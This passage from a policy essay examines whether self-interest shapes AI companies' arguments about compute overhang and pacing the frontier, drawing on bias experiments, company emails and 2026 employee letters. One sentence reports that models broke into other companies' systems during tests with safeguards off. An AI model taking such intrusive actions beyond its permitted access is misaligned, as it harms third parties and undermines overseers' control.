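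The design trades one danger for another, because a stronger model exists during the wait whether or not anyone may use it. A thief could copy it, and METR notes that training a model is much less reversible than using or releasing it. A longer wait also builds up more unused capability. If a government imposed the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggested in August and later removed it overnight, researchers would gain nine months of progress in their tools at once.

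Waiting periods also slow AI only to a limited extent. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the AI Futures Project's model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, nevertheless prefers blocking internal use to moving compute. elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) consider a limit on research compute about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. The limit slows AI immediately, whereas a lag has more long-term benefits, so they would ideally combine the two.

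### Whether anyone can control the stock

These proposals and the case for speed both assume that unused chips, methods or models can pile up during a delay, that developers who use them all at once can make a large jump in capability, and that a large jump is more dangerous than a gradual increase. People who favour restraint disagree about the value of time with capable systems, so views on this don't distinguish them from people who favour speed. The AI Futures Project wants more of that time, while Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI becomes that capable.

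They disagree about whether people can control the stock of chips and methods. If the stock will grow whatever governments do, and any restriction will end suddenly, it makes sense to use chips and methods as they appear. If governments can limit the stock, monitor it and release it gradually, a delay need not end in a jump. This judgement could change Lifland's position. He favours a pause, but if China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to them.

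The evidence that governments could control hardware is stronger than the evidence that they could control methods. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and that ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, although clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Better methods can spread without any of this hardware. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty that the paper proposes.

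A halt could be justified even if control were not certain. Suppose continuing at full speed carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, while a halt lowers the risk to 10 percent if it holds but raises it to 60 percent if it collapses and all the accumulated compute is put to use at once. The halt is safer as long as its chance of collapse is below 60 percent. Belrose would probably put that chance high. Scher and colleagues give no figure, writing only that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

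## How incentives shape which argument a company adopts

Worry about unused compute can justify either faster development or a cap on chip production, and the evidence doesn't yet show which is wiser. A company that has to choose may well pick the one that suits it, even if nobody there is dishonest. Its staff may examine welcome arguments less closely than unwelcome ones. It may hire and keep people who already agree. Investors may fund only founders whose beliefs allow them to build. And people inside the company may raise few objections to an argument that doesn't require it to give anything up.

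### What taking a side does to judgement

Experiments on how having a stake changes people's judgement often use legal disputes, because experimenters can randomly assign people to either side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what a judge who had read the same material had awarded, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Participants earned a small bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the judge's award of $30,560. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes.

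Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case. In those pairs, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by about $18,600 on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. Others learned their side only after reading the case and making their guesses, just before negotiating. Their guesses differed by about $6,900 on average, which can only be chance, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle.

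Both groups had the same money at stake once they began to bargain, so the stake alone does not explain the difference. It mattered whether people knew their side while they were reading. In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides on this research, Autor (2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Someone who first studies the overhang argument after joining an AI company is like a participant who knew their side before reading. A company could check for this bias by asking recruits to write down their estimates before they start work and again a year later.

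*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, and again fewer pairs settled when participants knew their roles while reading. But the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis that included the original result gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success. The direction of the 1995 result is therefore better supported than its size. They also found that knowing the roles reduced settlement entirely by leading participants to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour.

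Stronger evidence comes from a classroom exercise in which 391 law students, over six semesters, argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading (Spamann 2020, *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*). More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The students who had played judges fell in between. In most semesters the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. In the last two semesters, half of the students saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect.

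Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this. Other researchers found that the bias persists after people give up their role, when they no longer have a motive to distort their view. People may build a coherent story around their side and then keep it. If so, an AI executive who sold every share might still believe the overhang argument, and this would not show that money had never influenced the belief.

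Paying people to be accurate and warning them about the bias don't seem to help much either. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an experiment in which a reward of 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling failed to reduce the bias. In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about the bias before they negotiated. The participants then expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

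Asking people to argue against themselves has worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. But a later study of practising lawyers with real cases could not reproduce the benefit. The study suggested that people resist such exercises more when they have more invested in the outcome. Stark and Milyavsky found, in an experiment with 468 law students, that listing weaknesses reduced bias in predictions of the court's decision but not in judgements of what was fair.

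Staff at an AI company are more like the practising lawyers than the students. They have invested years of work, and they will never find out how sudden takeoff would have been after a pause. They also chose their side, as practising lawyers can. Spamann notes that this choice complicates the evidence from practising lawyers, since a lawyer may take a case because it already looked strong.

### Hiring, funding and internal challenge

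A company's average opinion can shift a long way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half the staff accept the overhang argument and half doubt it, and that each year 5 percent of those who accept it leave, compared with 20 percent of the doubters. If the company hires nobody, about 70 percent of the remaining staff will accept the argument after five years.

Some doubters do leave. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with Coxon, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent, and stayed. Fear of AI is evidently not enough to make people leave. To measure how far turnover shapes opinion, a researcher would need to survey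 the same people when they join, while they work there and when they leave. If those who left were more sceptical than those who stayed, and few people changed their views, turnover would explain the company's opinion better than bias would.

Investors filter beliefs earlier, even if they have no view on takeoff speed, because a founder who thinks nobody should build powerful AI for ten years has no AI company for them to fund. This explains why the heads of AI companies have some argument for building, but not why it is the overhang argument. An argument about beating a rival country or curing diseases would satisfy investors just as well. Anthropic has raised money and gone public while warning of catastrophe, so investors evidently tolerate alarming beliefs as long as the founder keeps building.

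Critics could test the effect of funding by comparing founders with similar technical records, only some of whom had made binding commitments in advance to stop under stated conditions. If the founders with commitments raised much less money, investors would be selecting against restraint. Pitch documents would show whether companies mentioned overhang at all when they asked for money.

Internal scrutiny affects the choice of argument more directly. A proposal to delay a model by six months threatens the plans of the sales, product and finance teams, so each has a reason to look for mistakes in it. An argument for carrying on gives them no such reason. Suppose each team that examines a seriously flawed argument has an independent 40 percent chance of finding the flaw. At least one of four teams would find it about 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single team. Flawed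 arguments would therefore survive more often when they suited the teams' plans, even if every reviewer was honest.

OpenAI sought outside criticism of its 2023 statement by sending drafts to Soares and Christiano, among others, but Altman still did not estimate the size of the overhang. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter about AI risks that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Records of internal reviews would show whether proposals to slow down drew more objections and took longer to approve than proposals to speed up.

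If companies keep an argument because it doesn't restrict what they want to do, they should lose interest in it once it does. OpenAI's record loosely fits this prediction, since its 2025 safety statement dropped compute overhang, which counted against buying chips, and kept gradualism, which did not. The same pattern would appear if Altman had honestly changed his mind, so only internal discussion from those years could show which explanation is right.

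### Proof from private documents

Alexander's comparison with ExxonMobil is useful because historians have the oil company's records. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all the available forecasts of global warming that the company's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists.

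Exxon's scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted roughly when human-caused warming would first be detectable. The company's public statements contradicted these findings on each of these points. ExxonMobil disputes the charge that it misled people, and its executives may have distrusted their scientists. But the private forecasts and the public claims were about the same questions, and anyone can check the forecasts against later temperatures. This makes the evidence much stronger than the fact that the company profited from doubt.

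The equivalent for the overhang argument would be a company's internal forecast that a year's delay would hardly change takeoff, written while the company publicly warned that delay makes takeoff faster. Critics have offered no such document. The nearest thing may be the forecasts OpenAI commissioned about GPT-4, which favoured a longer wait. OpenAI didn't follow the forecasters' advice, but it published the result itself, which is the opposite of what ExxonMobil did.

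An email from OpenAI's first weeks shows a smaller gap between public and private reasons. OpenAI had promised to share its research widely when it launched in December 2015. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding mission.

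The email reveals a reason for openness that the public announcement did not emphasise, and a plan to reverse the policy later. It does not show that the public reason was false, since Sutskever repeated in it that everyone should benefit from AI and argued only that this did not require publishing the science. Someone who joined OpenAI for its openness could fairly feel misled, but the case against OpenAI is much weaker than the case against ExxonMobil.

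Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, worried that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with overwhelming amounts of hardware. He made this connection between hardware and fast takeoff seven years before Altman's statement, and he used it as a reason to share less, not to build sooner.

Musk's lawsuit also revealed a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that the argument about China is a newer excuse for building AI, but Altman was making the same kind of argument about Google before OpenAI existed. Neither email mentions compute overhang, and the critics who call Altman's use of the overhang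 argument opportunistic quote nothing about it from the lawsuit.

Companies' private practice can also differ from their public assurances. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that companies' published safety evaluations may not reflect how they use their models internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that some safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. This is a good reason to want outside access to company records, but it does not show that anyone's stated reason for going fast was insincere.

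### Employees who want a way to slow down

Many employees of AI companies say that speed is unsafe despite their financial interest in it, so financial interest does not simply determine belief. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the first day, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison later counted 1,324, including Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among them.

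Many of the signatories presumably hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown, but signing put little of that money at risk. Suppose an employee holds $2 million in shares, a slowdown would cut their value by a tenth, and one more signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 10,000. Signing would then cost the employee $20 on average. People may have worried more about annoying their employer. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories (267) did not give their names publicly.

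The letter also asked for little. It requested tools for slowing down rather than a slowdown itself, and an international effort that would apply to competitors too. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, which a company can believe without changing anything it is doing now.

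Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why self-interest might favour such a letter. In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. An AI company may want every company to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Its executives could then, without contradiction, support an international agreement and keep racing until one exists. Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

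*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November on doubts inside the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. These doubts are harder to explain by financial interest alone, because stopping would cost employees far more than supporting future tools would.

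Some of these employees make the same accusation as outside critics. They fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several said that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

Mills does not say what share of employees have these doubts, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. One remedy under discussion is for companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell products built on them. This would also suit the companies, because it would protect those models from copying. An employee who opposes releasing a model is therefore not necessarily giving up much money, though one who opposes training it probably is.

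Insiders also see evidence that other people don't. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, notes that a research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, while a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use roughly 3 million in the same time. The insiders also had a model that nobody outside could buy. Working with such a model may alarm them enough to outweigh their interest in believing that it is safe. Parekh adds, as a devil's advocate, that without government action these worries may be the next best way to slow the industry down.

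Incentives could still play a more modest role. Employees can be worried while their company publishes the arguments that let it continue, because the people who write its public case are not a random sample of its staff. Incentives would then affect which beliefs reach the public more than what everyone inside the company believes. Trent reports that in September 2026 Altman quickly agreed with Amodei's call to slow the frontier, which is hard to explain even on this account unless slowing down had become good for business.

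### When slowing down is good for business

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing. But he argues that pacing, by slowing improvement, would also reduce several problems that the leading companies face because their models are improving so fast. He calls these problems overhangs.

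This reverses the 2023 argument, in which Altman worried that compute would pile up if AI advanced too late. Thompson's overhangs grow because AI advances too quickly for everything around it to keep up. One of them is the capability overhang, which OpenAI had described in January as a problem for customers and countries, but which Thompson treats as a problem for the companies themselves.

Thompson's discussion focuses on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Earlier in 2026, Thompson argued that much of the recent improvement in AI agents came from integrating the model closely with the harness, and that companies owning both would therefore keep more of the profit. By September Thompson was less sure, having tried to build a harness and found it hard but possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also told Thompson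 that Microsoft uses a single harness with models from several companies.

If customers can swap one company's model for another's inside the same harness, the companies earn less from their models. A company that spends all its effort on the next model may also leave others to build the products that make the current one useful. A slower frontier would give OpenAI and Anthropic time to build those products themselves.

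Other commentators have made related accusations. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Trent writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already at the front. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) presents pacing as a way to go faster, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

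Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees slowing down as against the companies' interest. Karpf thinks Amodei is right that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned." As evidence, Karpf notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. If Karpf is right, any real slowdown by Anthropic would be a sacrifice and would deserve some credit, whereas if Thompson is right, it may be good strategy. They cannot both be right about the same slowdown, although a short delay might help a company and a long one might ruin it.

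The best reply to Thompson is that a company can work on its products without its rivals' agreement. If Anthropic gained on balance from a slower frontier, it could move researchers to harnesses now and train its next model later. Amodei instead offers to wait 14 days alone and wants a law before waiting longer. This suggests that slowing down alone would hurt Anthropic commercially, and that any commercial benefit depends on competitors slowing down too. Thompson could answer that this is why the companies want a rule that covers everyone. But the rule would be in their interest only if it helped their products more than having weaker models hurt them, and nobody has published that calculation.

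A safety rule can be both profitable and right. Thompson accepts that the companies are sincere, which makes his argument fairer than an accusation of lying but leaves open whether pacing would reduce the danger. He has strong views on that subject himself, and wrote in an earlier article, quoted by Reece (2026), that he finds global regulation of AI so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice" on people working things out. Readers should judge both the point about harnesses and Amodei's reasons on their merits.

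### Making the explanation testable

Critics can now cite self-interest to explain both why OpenAI wanted to go fast in 2023 and why it wanted to slow down in 2026. An explanation that fits both outcomes after the fact is weak unless it could also have predicted them. Suppose one critic says beforehand that self-interest makes acceleration 90 percent likely, and a second gives acceleration and restraint equal odds. The evidence favours the first critic by 1.8 to 1 if the company accelerates, and the second by 5 to 1 if it slows down. Someone who waits for the outcome and then finds a motive for it doesn't take the first critic's risk of being wrong, and learns nothing from either result.

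To test whether a company's interests influence which argument it adopts, a critic has to say in advance what the company stands to gain, and find cases where the profitable course and the safer one differ.

| Event | If interest drives the company's position | If concern about safety drives it |
|---|---|---|
| The company falls behind its rivals | It becomes less keen on limits that would freeze the ranking | Its support for limits stays the same |
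| Its products catch up with its models | It wants to resume faster training | It waits until safety tests improve |
| Safety tests improve while its products still lag | It finds new reasons to wait | It resumes |
| Lawmakers choose between several limits | It backs the one that costs it least | It backs the one that reduces risk most |

The choice between limits may be the easiest of these to observe. The options that Lifland and colleagues put to the US government include a minimum share of compute for serving customers, which would bring in revenue, and a ban on using recent models for AI research, which would take away much of the advantage companies gain by building them. A company that lobbied hard for the first and against the second would be acting as Thompson predicts, unless it could show that the first was also safer.

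The slowdowns of 2026 could reflect either concern about safety or commercial interest. OpenAI's halts followed break-ins and bad test results, which fits concern about safety, but a company also has a commercial reason to avoid another scandal. Anthropic delayed pretraining without a prior incident, so avoiding embarrassment is a less likely motive, but the delay lasted only six weeks, and the company might have used that time profitably for product work.

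A change in incentives would better show whether companies' arguments follow their interests. Lifland and colleagues point out that under an enforced ceiling on risk, companies would gain from agreeing to use AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's measured risk. If companies that had dismissed such methods as impractical began to praise them soon after the ceiling took effect, with no new research to explain the change, self-interest would be the most likely reason. If their engineers kept raising the same technical objections even though these now went against the company's interests, the objections would deserve more trust than they do today.
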